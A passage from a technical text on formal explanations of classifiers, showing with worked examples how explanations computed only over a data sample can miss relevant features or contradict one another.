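| Preferred, from a sample | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the preferred explanations, computed over all possible inputs, have every property.

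### When a sample stands in for the input space

The last row of the table covers a faster approach that treats only the inputs in a sample, such as the training data, as possible. For m inputs with n features, Cooper and Amgoud find a minimal sufficient explanation in time proportional to mn², and any of the coverage-based kinds in time proportional to m²n². The method uses only the model's predictions, so it works for any neural network.

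Relevancy also becomes easy to decide, although Cooper and Amgoud do not discuss it. The path-set algorithm works with sampled inputs in place of leaves. The set for each input of another class consists of the features on which that input differs from v. The algorithm then takes time proportional to m²n.

The answers can be wrong for the model, however. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier that predicts 1 when (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) holds, and explain the input (1, 1, 1, 1) from a sample of six inputs:

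| Sampled input | Class | Differs from (1, 1, 1, 1) on |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, 3, 4 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1, 3 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | |

The sample's minimal difference sets are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, which give the explanations {1} and {3, 4}. Over all inputs, the explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Feature 2 is relevant, but it looks irrelevant in the sample because no sampled input has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. If feature 2 were the protected feature, the auditor would wrongly clear this decision.

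Sample-based explanations can also contradict one another. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's samples, all three second-hand cars with powerful engines are expensive, and the only red car is cheap. "Powerful engine" then explains why a car is expensive and "red" explains why a car is cheap, but a red car with a powerful engine fits both explanations. Explanations that hold over all possible inputs cannot conflict in this way, because such a car would have to be both expensive and cheap.

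Constraints learned from data carry the same risk. In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) mine rules from a dataset and use them to improve the explanations of decision trees and random forests. A mined rule may have exceptions that do not appear in the dataset. In the district model, if even one resident of district 0 belongs to group 1, {1} is no longer sufficient and the group becomes irrelevant again.
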